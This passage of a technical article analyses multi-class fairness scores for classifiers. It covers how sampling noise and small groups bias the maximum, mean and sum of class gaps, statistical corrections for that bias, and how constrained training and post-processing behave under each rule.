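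Noise can also change which model looks fairer, because the bias depends on the pattern of the true gaps. Here are two four-class models, again with a standard error of 0.03 for each class:

| True recall gaps | True maximum | Average measured maximum | True mean | Average measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 in all four classes | 0.15 | 0.181 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 0.15 in one class, 0 in the rest | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.0375 | 0.055 |

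The estimated maximum is too high when several classes are nearly tied for the largest gap, because chance usually inflates the estimate for at least one of them. The estimated mean and sum are too high when many classes have little or no gap. If the second model's only gap were 0.17 instead of 0.15, it would be less fair than the first model under the maximum rule, but its estimated maximum would still be lower on average.

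### One rare class in one small group

The standard errors are rarely equal. Suppose a lender tests its classifier on 10,000 applicants, 90% of them from group A, and recall is 0.80 for every outcome in both groups.

| Outcome merited | People in group A | People in group B | Standard error | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2,700 | 300 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Small loan | 2,520 | 280 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
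| Standard loan | 3,600 | 400 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Premium loan | 180 | 20 | 0.094 | 0.075 |

The maximum averages about 0.08, and in roughly three samples out of four it comes from premium loans. The score therefore depends mostly on 20 people, 0.2% of the sample, each of whom can change group B's recall by 0.05. In about 9% of samples, the classifier gets 13 or fewer of the 20 right by chance, which gives a gap of at least 0.15 if group A's measured recall is 0.80.

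The mean is less sensitive, averaging 0.033, but premium loans still contribute more than half of that. The lender would need about 99,000 applicants to bring the standard error for premium loans down to 0.03.

### The student-dropout results

One result from Grazioso and colleagues shows how much the maximum can depend on small groups. In one analysis, they grouped the students in their data by gender and international status. They split the data into ten parts, or folds, and tested a model on each fold after training it on the other nine. The average demographic-parity gaps over the ten folds were 0.3922 for dropout, 0.2664 for enrolled and 0.4140 for graduate. The multi-class score, which should be the largest gap, was 0.4837.

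One possible explanation is that the class with the largest gap changes from fold to fold, as it evidently did in the comparison by international status alone. Suppose the dropout gap is 0.60 in half the folds and 0.30 in the others, the graduate gap is the reverse, and the enrolled gap is always 0.30. The dropout and graduate gaps then average 0.45 each, and the enrolled gap averages 0.30. But the largest gap in every fold is 0.60, so the average maximum is 0.60.

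Unless the code departs from the published definitions, the class with the largest gap must have changed at least once between folds. If graduation had the largest gap in every fold, the average maximum would be at its lower limit, exactly 0.4140, but the score is 0.4837. The score is also below the upper limit of 0.5363, which is half the sum of the class gaps, averaged over the folds. With three classes, the maximum can't exceed half that sum.

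Grazioso and colleagues repeated the experiment after adding synthetic students to the training data, and the results also support this reading of the code. With only two groups, half the sum of the average gaps again equals the multi-class score, at 0.2147 for gender and 0.1564 for international status. With four groups, the score is 0.4359, which lies between the limits of 0.3579 and 0.4941.

A large part of the 0.4837 could be noise rather than unfairness, although the published averages don't show how much. International men make up only 0.68% of the students, so a fold of 500 students would contain three or four of them. In a group of three, the predicted graduation rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even if the classifier's true rate of predicting graduation is 0.50 for everyone, the rate measured in that group is always at least 1/6 away from 0.50, and 0.25 away on average.

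Equalized odds divides these few students again by their true class. After Grazioso and colleagues added synthetic students, the equalized-odds score for the four groups rose from 0.6139 to 0.9003, which they describe as an alarming disparity. But they added the synthetic students only to the training folds, so the groups in the test folds were as small as before. A cell with one student can only have a rate of 0 or 1, so misclassifying that student creates a gap of 0.90 with a group whose recall is 0.90. Empty cells would create large gaps too if the code records their rate as zero. The score is poor evidence of unfairness without the number of students in each cell.

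Each student appears in exactly one test fold, so combining the predictions from all ten folds before calculating the rates would have reduced this noise. The group of international men would have been ten times as large and the standard error about a third as big. The result would have described the average behaviour of ten models rather than that of any single model, but averaging the ten scores has the same limitation.

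### Counts and intervals

The easiest remedy is to publish the number of people behind each rate, since "13 of 20" is much more informative than "65%". The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a rate based on one or two people may reveal what happened to them. An auditor may have to hide the smallest cells, and should then say which ones.

Confidence intervals show how large the true gaps might be. An ordinary 95% interval for one gap extends 1.96 standard errors either way, but with ten classes there is a considerable chance that at least one interval misses the true gap. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain the true gaps in at least 95% of samples. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate among the classes. For ten gaps, each with a standard error of 0.03, this widens the margin from 0.059 to 0.084.

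These intervals suit the maximum rule, because the largest gap in any of them is an upper limit on the true maximum. However, the auditor can rarely use them to certify a fair model. In the ten-class example, the upper limit will typically be about 0.14 even though every true gap is zero. For the lender's four outcomes, the margin for premium loans is 0.24.

Many auditors prefer the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. The interval is usually the middle 95% of the results. This method works for many statistics but can fail badly for fairness scores, because a resampled gap contains both the error in the original sample and a second error from the resampling. In the ten-class example, the true maximum is zero, the measured maximum averages 0.056, and the bootstrap maximum averages 0.080,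 so the interval is centred further from the truth than the original score is.

An interval for the maximum, mean or sum that excludes zero is also weak evidence of unfairness. These scores can't be negative and are almost never exactly zero in a sample, so the interval will exclude zero for nearly any classifier. Bootstrapping the signed difference in each class avoids this problem, because that difference can be positive or negative.

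### Correcting the bias

The bias of an absolute gap is hard to remove because it depends on the true gap, which the auditor doesn't know. The bias of a squared gap is easier to remove because the estimate exceeds the true value, on average, by exactly the squared standard error, whatever the true gap is.

Lum and colleagues use this fact to correct the variance of a rate across G groups. The average measured variance is the true variance plus

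(1/G) Σₐ SE(a)²,

where SE(a) is the standard error of group a's rate. Their corrected score estimates this term and subtracts it. The statistician William Cochran introduced the same estimator in 1954 for a different purpose.

They also found that bootstrapping the corrected score brings the bias back, because the correction removes only one of the two errors in each resampled rate. Their "double-corrected" score removes both. For a resampled rate y based on n people, it uses

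2y(1 − y)/n − y(1 − y)/n²

in place of the usual squared standard error, y(1 − y)/n.

They tested this with 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. In some simulations every group had a true rate of 0.80, while in others the rates ran from 0.10 to 0.90. The table gives the share of 95% bootstrap intervals that contained the true variance:

| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
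|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the two-class Adult data and measured how much recall for high earners varied by race and by age. The oldest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal recall.

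The method carries over most easily to the root-mean-square of the class gaps. For each class, the auditor subtracts the squared standard error from the squared gap, then averages the results and takes the square root. In the ten-class example, the average squared gap and the average subtracted are both 0.0009, which leaves zero on average. In individual samples the result will sometimes be negative. Lum and colleagues replace negative values with zero, which makes the score slightly too high again.

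The correction is least reliable for small cells, where it matters most. If a cell has three people and the classifier is right about all of them, the estimated standard error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Dividing y(1 − y) by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimate of the squared standard error correct on average, but no formula works for a cell with one person.

Lum and colleagues do not correct the maximum, the mean absolute gap or the sum. A standard bootstrap correction for these scores subtracts from the measured score the difference between the average bootstrap score and the measured one. In the ten-class example, it lowers the average maximum from 0.056 to 0.033, so more than half the bias remains, and the same proportion remains for the mean and the sum.

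For the maximum, an auditor can instead split the sample in two. The auditor uses the first half to find the class with the largest gap and the group with the higher rate, then uses the second half to measure the signed difference for that class, in the same direction. On average, this estimate can't exceed the true maximum, because the auditor chose the class and direction without using the second half. However, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as with the full sample, and the estimate is too low when the auditor chooses the wrong class.

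Lum and colleagues point to other statistical methods for estimating how much a rate varies between groups, such as restricted maximum likelihood and techniques from meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies. They recommend testing these methods on simulated fairness data. The methods also estimate the overall spread, so they suit the root-mean-square better than the maximum.

### Pooling and weighting small cells

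Pooling reduces noise by combining cells. In the lender's sample, merging standard and premium loans would give group B 420 people instead of 20 and lower the standard error from 0.094 to 0.021. But if the classifier's recall for premium loans were 0.20 lower in group B than in group A, the merged recall would change by only about 0.01, which is too small to detect with a standard error of 0.021.

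Combining several years of data for the same class is often better, provided the classifier and the applicants haven't changed much. This keeps premium loans separate, but a new problem may take years to appear in the score. Merging groups, such as international men and women, would give a more reliable rate for international students but hide any disadvantage specific to the men.

Weighting keeps every cell but gives small ones less influence. Grazioso and colleagues note that Kearns and co-workers weight each subgroup's disparity by the subgroup's size because many subgroups contain too few people for a reliable estimate. With such a weight, a gap of 0.48 for international men would count as only about 0.003. This suppresses noise, but it would suppress a real gap of the same size just as much, a dilemma that Monnier and colleagues describe. An auditor who wants to protect small groups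 would do better to collect more data on them. Recall is calculated separately for each class and group, so the lender can include extra group B applicants who merit premium loans without distorting recall.

### From training data to new data

Noise can instead make the score too low when a developer measures fairness on the classifier's training data. A method that reduces gaps during training also reduces the part of those gaps that is due to chance, and that part will be different for new people.

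In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with the COMPAS data on reoffending. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalize demographic-parity gaps between men and women. With all four, the gap was noticeably larger on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. With some of the fairness methods, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training.

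They also derived upper bounds on the average difference between the two scores. The bounds depend on the number of people in each cell and on how much the trained model changes with the particular people in the training set. For demographic parity, the bound is lowest when the two groups are the same size. For equalized odds, it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and true class.

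Inspired by the first result, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, the demographic-parity gap between men and women on new data fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.136 to 0.126 for another. We can't tell from these figures whether the gaps shrank because the classifiers generalized better or because they were also fairer on the training data.

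For more than two classes, they halve the sum of the gaps within each true class, then add the results across the true classes. The number of classes does not appear in their bound on this score, because one person can change the rates in a cell by only a limited amount, however many outcomes there are.

However, more classes usually mean smaller cells. If a developer divides 8,000 people evenly between two groups and four classes, each cell has 1,000 people. With eight classes, each has 500, and the bound roughly doubles if the model depends on its training data to the same degree. The same argument applies to the largest of the half-sums as to their total. For their mean, the bound is divided by the number of classes, which roughly offsets the effect of smaller cells when the classes are equally common, but not when one class is rare, because the smallest cell then shrinks faster than the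 number of classes grows.

The bounds do not account for the upward bias in test scores. Laakom and colleagues compare the training score with the average score on a new sample of the same size, and that average is also too high when the cells are small. They also add 2 to the number of people in each cell to avoid dividing by zero. An auditor should not copy this, because in the lender's sample it would change a recall of 0.80 for premium loans to 0.79 in group A and 0.73 in group B, a gap of 0.06 between two groups that the classifier treats identically.

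## Training or correcting a classifier under each rule

A developer who has chosen a score can limit it during training or adjust a finished model's predictions until they meet the limit. Either way, the aim is the lowest error rate among classifiers whose score stays within the limit. The rule for combining gaps determines which gaps the developer closes, and much of this can be predicted from the form of the constraint without looking at data.

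### Separate limits or a shared budget

For two groups and demographic parity, let d(k) = r(k, A) − r(k, B) be the signed difference between the groups' rates for class k. Its absolute value is the gap. Under the maximum rule, the problem is

minimize the error rate, subject to |d(k)| ≤ ε for every class k.

Under the sum rule, it is

minimize the error rate, subject to Σₖ |d(k)| ≤ T.

A shared budget allows a large gap in one class if the other gaps are small enough. Under separate limits, a class that stays well below its limit doesn't let another class exceed its own. The mean rule with tolerance ε is the same problem as the sum rule with T = Kε.

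Most solvers need linear constraints, and absolute values aren't linear. Under the maximum rule, each limit |d(k)| ≤ ε splits into two linear constraints, d(k) ≤ ε and −d(k) ≤ ε. Under the sum rule, the developer can add an auxiliary variable t(k) for each class, require −t(k) ≤ d(k) ≤ t(k), and require the t(k) to add up to at most T. For K classes, this gives 2K + 1 inequalities, compared with 2K under the maximum rule.

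Under demographic parity, the sum constraint can also be written without auxiliary numbers, as a maximum constraint on a longer list of gaps. Half the sum equals the largest gap that merging the classes into two can produce, so limiting the sum to T is equivalent to limiting the gap to T/2 for every such merger. Four classes allow seven mergers, including the four that set one class against the rest. Ten classes allow 511, which makes the auxiliary numbers much more convenient.

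Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, give a general method for problems of this kind. Their classifier assigns each person a probability of receiving each class and then draws the class at random. The error rate and the group rates are linear in those probabilities, so the problem is a linear program. They write demographic parity as two inequalities for each class and group, with an optional separate tolerance for each group. The list of mergers also fits their framework.

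### Multipliers as prices

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. The combined expression is the Lagrangian. For the two rules it is

- maximum: error rate + Σₖ λ(k) d(k) − ε Σₖ |λ(k)|;
- sum: error rate + Σₖ λ(k) d(k) − T maxₖ |λ(k)|.

Training minimizes this expression over the classifier and maximizes it over the multipliers λ(k). Zhang and colleagues derive the first version, which has one multiplier for each class and group, and the second can be derived the same way.

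For the maximum, start with two non-negative multipliers per class, u(k) for d(k) ≤ ε and v(k) for −d(k) ≤ ε. The constraints then contribute

u(k) [d(k) − ε] + v(k) [−d(k) − ε].

Let λ(k) = u(k) − v(k). A class can't be at both limits at once, so at least one of the two multipliers is zero and u(k) + v(k) = |λ(k)|. The penalty therefore applies to the sum of the absolute multipliers.

For the sum rule, t(k) replaces ε, and the budget gets a multiplier μ. The coefficient of t(k) is then μ − u(k) − v(k), which must be zero because otherwise some choice of t(k) would make the expression arbitrarily low. Every |λ(k)| is therefore at most μ. The term −μT lowers the expression least when μ equals the largest |λ(k)|, so the penalty depends only on that largest value.

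At the solution, the multiplier terms cancel out, leaving only the error rate. That condition determines which classes can have a nonzero multiplier:

| Rule | Class with a gap at the tolerance or the largest gap | Class with a smaller gap | Class with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Any multiplier of the right sign | Zero | Zero |
| Sum or mean | ±μ | ±μ | Anything from −μ to μ |
| Root-mean-square | Proportional to the gap | Proportional to the gap | Zero |

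The table applies when the tolerance is positive but small enough to force some change. At a tolerance of zero, every rule requires every gap to be zero, so the problems are identical.

In the noise-free lending example from the first section, each point cut from the largest gap lowered accuracy by half a point at first, and by a full point once the gap was below 0.05. These slopes, 0.5 and 1, are the sums of the absolute multipliers, for instance 0.25 for each of two classes and then 0.25 for each of four. Under the sum rule, μ is also 0.25, since removing all four gaps, a total of 0.40, lowers accuracy by 10 points.

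In that example, reducing any of the gaps by a given amount loses the same accuracy, so the sum rule gives no reason to start with any one of them. In practice the losses differ, because a lender loses little accuracy by changing decisions it was unsure about. Under the sum rule, the reductions that lose the least accuracy come first. A gap goes to zero if closing it loses less than μ in accuracy per unit of reduction, and it may stay as it is if even the first reduction loses more than that. Under the maximum rule, the method chooses which gaps to correct by their size, however much accuracy that takes.

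Under demographic parity, anyone moved out of one predicted class must enter another, so the relevant quantity is the accuracy lost by moving people from a class where their group has a surplus to one where it has a shortfall.

If the gap in refusals matters most, a shared limit on the sum of the gaps may still leave it large. Giving refusals a severity weight of five in the sum raises the upper limit on their multiplier from μ to 5μ, so the method will give up as much as five times more accuracy to reduce that gap by one point. A simpler safeguard is to keep the shared limit and add a separate one for refusals.

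With more than two groups, the Lagrangian also depends on whether the developer first sums the gaps over classes or first takes the largest gap in each class. If the developer sums over classes first, and each comparison between groups has its own budget T, the penalty is T times the sum, over comparisons, of each comparison's largest absolute multiplier. If the developer takes the largest gap in each class and then sums, the penalty is T times the largest class total, where a class's total is the sum of its absolute multipliers over all comparisons.

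### How a correction changes one prediction

For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian breaks up into a separate problem for each applicant, which makes the optimal classifier surprisingly simple. It calculates a corrected score for every class and picks the highest. Zhang and colleagues give this score for demographic parity as

corrected score of class k = P(k | x) + Σₐ λ(k, a) × (1 − P(a | x)/w(a)).

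P(k | x) is the probability that an applicant with file x merits class k. P(a | x) is the probability that this applicant belongs to group a, and w(a) is the group's share of all applicants. The classifier uses P(a | x), so it doesn't require the applicant's actual group as input. If the file contains no information about group membership, P(a | x) = w(a) and the correction is zero.

A positive λ(k, a) means that group a receives class k too often, by exactly the permitted amount. The formula above follows the paper's appendix, but the paper's summary of its constraints subtracts in the opposite order, so the sign is worth checking in any implementation.

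Suppose a lender has three outcomes and two groups of equal size. Group A's refusal rate is at the upper limit, group B's is at the lower limit, and the other two outcomes are within their limits. The multipliers for refusals are 0.05 for group A and −0.05 for group B, and all the others are zero. An applicant's file suggests an 80% chance of belonging to group A. The two factors in brackets are then 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6 and 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, so the correction for refusals is

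0.05 × (−0.6) + (−0.05) × 0.6 = −0.06.

| Outcome | Predicted probability | Correction, maximum rule | Corrected score | Correction, sum rule | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| Standard loan | 0.38 | 0 | **0.38** | +0.03 | **0.41** |
| Premium loan | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.03 | 0.23 |

The correction changes the lender's decision on this applicant from a refusal to a standard loan, although the standard-loan class has no correction of its own under the maximum rule. The gaps in uncorrected classes can therefore still change, and even grow, as long as they stay within the limit. If the same file had indicated an 80% probability that the applicant belonged to group B, the refusal score would have risen to 0.48.

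The last two columns use the multipliers for an equivalent sum constraint. Group A has a surplus of refusals and a shortfall of both kinds of loan, so the multipliers are equal in size, with one sign for refusals and the opposite sign for both kinds of loan. All three scores are 0.03 higher than under the maximum rule, so the same class still scores highest and the two rules produce the same classifier. This is always the case with two groups and three classes. With four or more classes, the corrections can differ by more than a constant, so the two rules can lead to different decisions.

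For equal opportunity, the general formula multiplies the predicted probability by a factor instead of adding to it. The factor for class k is

1 + Σₐ λ(k, a) × (1/P(k) − P(a | x, k)/P(k, a)),

where P(k) is the share of applicants who merit class k, P(k, a) is the share who merit it and belong to group a, and P(a | x, k) is the probability of group a given the file and the true class. The division by P(k, a) makes the correction very sensitive in small cells. If only 0.2% of applicants are in group B and merit a premium loan, an error of 0.001 in that multiplier can change the factor by about 0.5.

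### Finding the multipliers

Zhang and colleagues find the multipliers by minimizing

average over applicants of the highest corrected score + ε Σ |λ(k, a)|.

The class with the highest score switches abruptly at a tie, which makes the minimization awkward. The method therefore gives each class a probability proportional to exp(corrected score/τ), where τ is a small positive number. With τ = 0.01, the lender would grant the applicant in the example a standard loan with a probability of 88% and refuse with a probability of 12%. Always choosing the class with the highest score removes this randomness, but the fairness gap may then slightly exceed the tolerance. The smoothing can raise the error rate by at most τ times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, or 1.4 percentage points for four classes and τ = 0.01.

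The correction of a finished model has four steps:

1. Train one model to predict the class and another to predict the group from the file and the class.
2. Calculate the corrected decisions with the current multipliers, starting from zero, and measure the signed differences.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to its signed difference.
4. Move each multiplier towards zero by a fixed amount proportional to ε, stopping at zero, and return to step 2.

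Small gaps get no correction because of the fourth step. Their multipliers move away from zero by less than the amount by which the method then shrinks them.

For the sum rule, standard optimization theory gives a different fourth step, which caps the largest multipliers at a common level. Suppose two groups have the signed differences below, and the developer uses a step size of 0.1 with a tolerance of either 0.10 under the maximum rule or 0.20 under the sum rule. For simplicity, the example uses one multiplier per class.

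| Outcome | Signed difference | Multiplier after step 3 | After shrinking (maximum) | After capping (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Small loan | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Standard loan | −0.10 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Premium loan | −0.14 | −0.014 | −0.004 | −0.008 |

Shrinking reduces every multiplier by 0.010, or to zero if it is smaller than that. Capping reduces the three largest multipliers by a total of 0.020. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so a developer can switch rules by replacing one operation.

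Zhang and colleagues also use the multipliers during training. Each training example gets a weight for every class. The weight is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, plus a correction that depends on the person's group. With the multipliers from the three-class example, the weight for refusals is 0.10 lower for everyone in group A and 0.10 higher for everyone in group B. Adding a constant keeps all the weights positive. The algorithm alternates between training the model on these weights for a few steps and updating the multipliers. To get a single fixed classifier, the developer averages the multipliers over all rounds and trains once more.

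Neither version guarantees that the fairness gap will stay within the tolerance on new people. The theoretical bounds on how far the gap can exceed the tolerance depend on the amount of data and, for a corrected model, on how well the model predicts classes and groups.

### Other ways to encode the rule

Denis and colleagues solve the maximum problem for two groups when the classifier may use each person's group. Their optimal rule subtracts λ(k)/w(A) from the probability of class k in group A and adds λ(k)/w(B) in group B, where w(A) and w(B) are the groups' shares of the population. The smaller group gets the larger shift because changing a given number of decisions moves its rate further. If λ(k) is 0.01 and the groups make up 90% and 10% of applicants, the shifts are about 0.011 and 0.10.

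Their proof requires that ties between classes almost never happen, so they add a little random noise to the estimated probabilities. They learn the probabilities from one dataset and choose the multipliers on another. The second dataset needs only files and group membership, so a lender can use recent applicants without waiting to see who repays.

Xian and colleagues instead start by choosing a target rate for each class and group, keeping the largest difference between any two groups within the tolerance. They then assign people to classes at those rates so that the total expected error is as low as possible. The expected error of assigning someone class k is 1 minus the probability that k is correct. To use the sum rule, a developer would only change the restriction on the target rates.

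Alghamdi and colleagues apply their ratio limits separately to every class and group, so the limits are a form of the maximum rule. Their method finds the fair probabilities closest to the original model's, rather than the fair classifier with the fewest errors. The solution multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the multipliers.

The factors are exponentials when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice. If the factor for refusals is exp(−0.3), or 0.74, and the others are 1, the applicant's probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20 become 0.35, 0.43 and 0.22 after rescaling to sum to 1. As with Putzel and Lee's method, the lender has to draw outcomes at random from these probabilities for the limits to apply to its actual decisions.

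*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends a two-class training method by Agarwal and co-workers to several classes. For demographic parity with two groups, the method uses four inequalities per class, which set an upper and a lower limit on the difference between each group's prediction rate and the overall rate. A classifier with four loan outcomes therefore needs 16 inequalities. A developer can add the inequalities for equalized odds to train under both criteria at once.

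The method trains an ordinary classifier many times. Before each round, it recalculates the multipliers with an exponential formula that gives the largest multipliers to the inequalities violated most so far. It then computes a weight for each class on each training example, relabels each example with its highest-weight class, and trains on the new labels. The final classifier uses one of the trained models, chosen at random, for each decision.

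The multipliers can add up to at most a fixed number B, so the penalty is at most B times the largest excess over the tolerance. This makes the method a maximum rule even when it can't satisfy every inequality. The developer could switch to a sum penalty just by limiting each multiplier to B instead, which would make the penalty at most B times the sum of the excesses.

The published formula adds the fairness term to a class's weight, so the term must be negative for a class that the person's group already receives too often. The relabelling discards information when there are three or more classes. If an applicant's weights are 0.9 for a standard loan, 0.8 for a premium loan and −1 for refusal, the training step treats a premium loan as no better than a refusal. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that the method converges if each round finds a nearly optimal classifier for the full set of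 weights, which relabelling doesn't guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' training loss avoids this problem by keeping a weight for every class.

Rouzot and colleagues impose the limits without multipliers. Their integer program has a variable for each training example and class, equal to 1 if the points tables predict that class and 0 otherwise. Averages of these variables give the group rates, and two linear inequalities keep each gap within a common tolerance. A shared budget would need only the auxiliary numbers t(k) and one more inequality. The program finds a single classifier with whole-number points, so the group rates change in jumps. A gap may therefore end up below the limit even where a slightly larger gap would have allowed better accuracy. The program enforces the limits only on the training data.

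### Combining losses between the mean and the maximum

Dentcheva and Tian combine classification losses instead of gaps. They calculate a loss for each group in each class, combine the losses across groups within each class, and then combine the results across classes. At each stage they can use a *risk measure*, a formula from finance that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

One option mixes the mean with the *average value-at-risk*, which is the mean of the worst share α of the list:

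(1 − κ) × mean + κ × mean of the worst share α.

When κ = 0, this is the mean. When κ = 1, it is the maximum if α is small enough to cover only the worst entry. With κ = 1, α = 0.5 and four equally weighted classes, it is the average of the two worst entries.

Another option, the *mean-upper-semideviation*, adds κ times the typical amount by which entries exceed the mean, with κ between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, it stays closer to the mean. Applied to the gaps of the two loan models, it would give model P a score of 0.10 + 0.05κ and model Q a score of 0.15, so P would be fairer for every κ below 1 and would tie with Q at κ = 1.

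For one class and two groups with losses L(A) and L(B), the simplest form is

w(A) L(A) + w(B) L(B) + κ w(A) w(B) |L(A) − L(B)|,

where w(A) and w(B) are now the groups' shares of the class. The last term penalizes a difference between the groups, but there is no tolerance that the difference must meet. It also carries little weight when one group is small. The factor w(A) w(B) is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 for a split of 90% to 10%.

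Unlike all the gap rules, these risk measures never fall when a loss rises, so they don't reward levelling down.

In the final stage, Dentcheva and Tian penalize differences between class losses, which discourages a classifier from doing well on easy classes and badly on hard ones. These differences can exist even if the classifier treats every group identically, so the weight on this stage isn't a weight on unfairness between groups.

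### Penalty weights and the number of classes

Instead of setting a tolerance, many developers minimize

error rate + c × fairness score

with a fixed weight c. Under the sum rule, this allows each multiplier to be as large as c. Under the mean rule, the limit is c/K, because the score divides every gap by K. Under the maximum rule, the absolute multipliers can add up to at most c.

In the noise-free example, removing one point of class gap lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point. With c = 0.5, a developer who penalizes the sum accepts a loss of up to half a point of accuracy per point of gap, and so removes every gap. A developer who penalizes the mean, with the same weight and data, accepts a loss of at most an eighth of a point because there are four classes, and so removes none.

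| Number of classes | Most accuracy given up per point of class gap, sum with c = 0.5 | The same for the mean with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |

The fairness criterion determines which weight keeps its meaning as the number of classes, K, grows. Under demographic parity, half the sum is the share of people who would need a different outcome to close the gaps, so a weight of 0.5 on the sum trades off wrong decisions against that share at the same rate for any K. A fixed weight on the mean becomes weaker with each added class.

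For recall gaps the reverse is true, at least when the classes are equally common. Each class then contains 1/K of the people, so closing a gap by misclassifying some of the group with higher recall lowers accuracy roughly in proportion to 1/K. The mean also divides each gap by K, so a fixed weight on the mean has roughly the same effect as K grows. A fixed weight on the sum becomes stricter, because closing each gap lowers accuracy by less while the penalty on the gap stays the same.

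A penalty can also skip most of the fairness–accuracy curve. In the noise-free example, any weight c below 0.25 on the sum leaves all the gaps open, and any weight above 0.25 closes them all. Only a weight of exactly 0.25 allows a classifier in between, because every point on the line is then equally good. A tolerance can reach each of those points, and its meaning doesn't depend on how much accuracy is lost by closing the gaps.

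## Testing whether the fairness–accuracy curve depends on the rule

A lender that switches from the maximum to the mean may have to give up more accuracy than before, less, or the same amount. Part of the answer follows from the definitions and holds for any data. The rest depends on which gaps are hard to close without losing accuracy, so it can only be determined by experiment.

### What the curves have in common

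Let A_max(t), A_mean(t) and A_sum(t) be the best accuracy that a classifier can reach under each rule at tolerance t. Limiting the mean to t is the same as limiting the sum to Kt, so

A_mean(t) = A_sum(Kt).

With a fixed list of classes, the curves for the mean and sum rules differ only in the scale of the horizontal axis, so an experiment can't show a real difference between them.

All the curves start at the same accuracy, because every rule allows the same classifiers at a tolerance of zero. That accuracy is at least the share of the most common class, because a classifier that gives everyone the same outcome has no gaps. Zhang and colleagues use such classifiers to show that their constraints always have a solution. The curves also end at the same accuracy, because a large enough tolerance allows the most accurate classifier under any rule. At that end, the curves differ only in the tolerance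 at which they become flat. If model P were the only classifier with the highest accuracy, that tolerance would be 0.20 under the maximum and 0.10 under the mean.

If classifiers may randomize and gaps are differences between rates, every curve is also concave, so each further increase of the same size in the tolerance adds no more accuracy than the one before. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between the best classifiers for two tolerances gives the average of their accuracies. It also averages each group's rates, so each gap is at most the average of its two original values, and the same is true of the maximum, mean and sum of the gaps. The combined classifier therefore meets the tolerance halfway between the two, and the best accuracy at that tolerance is at least the average.

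The argument works for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it can fail for ratios, because the ratio of two averages isn't the average of the two ratios. It can also fail when a developer needs a single deterministic classifier, although deterministic classifiers do as well as randomized ones under the continuity condition that Denis and colleagues assume. They show that a classifier that exceeds the tolerance can be more accurate than the best permitted one by at most a constant times the excess.

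Concavity gives a simple check on published curves. If a curve falls below the straight line between two of its points, the method has missed better classifiers, since choosing randomly between the models at those points would do better.

The maximum and the mean also limit each other. The mean never exceeds the maximum, so a classifier that meets a limit of t on the maximum meets the same limit on the mean. If the mean is at most t/K, the sum is at most t, so no single gap exceeds t. Together,

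A_mean(t/K) ≤ A_max(t) ≤ A_mean(t).

Because the mean curve is concave, raising the tolerance on the mean from zero to t/K recovers at least 1/K of the accuracy that raising it to t would recover. Suppose that exact equality lowers the accuracy of a four-class model by 8 points, and that a tolerance of 0.05 on the mean recovers 6 of them. The same tolerance on the maximum then recovers between 1.5 and 6 points. Under demographic parity with two groups, no gap can exceed half the sum of the gaps. This raises the lower limit on accuracy from A_mean(t/K) to A_mean(2t/K), so the tolerance on the maximum recovers at least 3 points in this example.

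With three classes, two groups and demographic parity, there is no freedom left. The maximum is always half the sum, so

A_max(t) = A_mean(2t/3).

Every classifier that meets one limit also meets the other, so experiments on data of this kind can't show whether the rule matters, however large the dataset. If the curves still differ after rescaling the axis, the cause must be the training method or noise. Under equal opportunity, however, the curves can differ even with two classes.

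### An example in which the curves differ

Suppose a lender's most accurate classifier has recall gaps of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Closing the first gap lowers accuracy by 0.10 per unit, so removing it completely loses 3 percentage points. Closing any of the others lowers accuracy by only 0.02 per unit. The loss might be larger for the first class because it contains far more people, so the same change in recall affects more decisions. For simplicity, the loss per unit is constant and closing one gap doesn't affect the others.

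With a tolerance of 0.10 on the maximum, the lender has to cut the first gap by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, which lowers accuracy by 0.020 + 0.002 = 0.022. With a tolerance of 0.10 on the mean, the gaps can total at most 0.40, so the lender has to remove 0.30 from the total of 0.70. It can leave the first gap at 0.30 and make all the cuts in the other three, where they reduce accuracy less. Accuracy then falls by only 0.006.

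The same reasoning gives the rest of both curves:

| Tolerance | Accuracy lost, maximum rule (points) | Accuracy lost, mean rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.175 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.075 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
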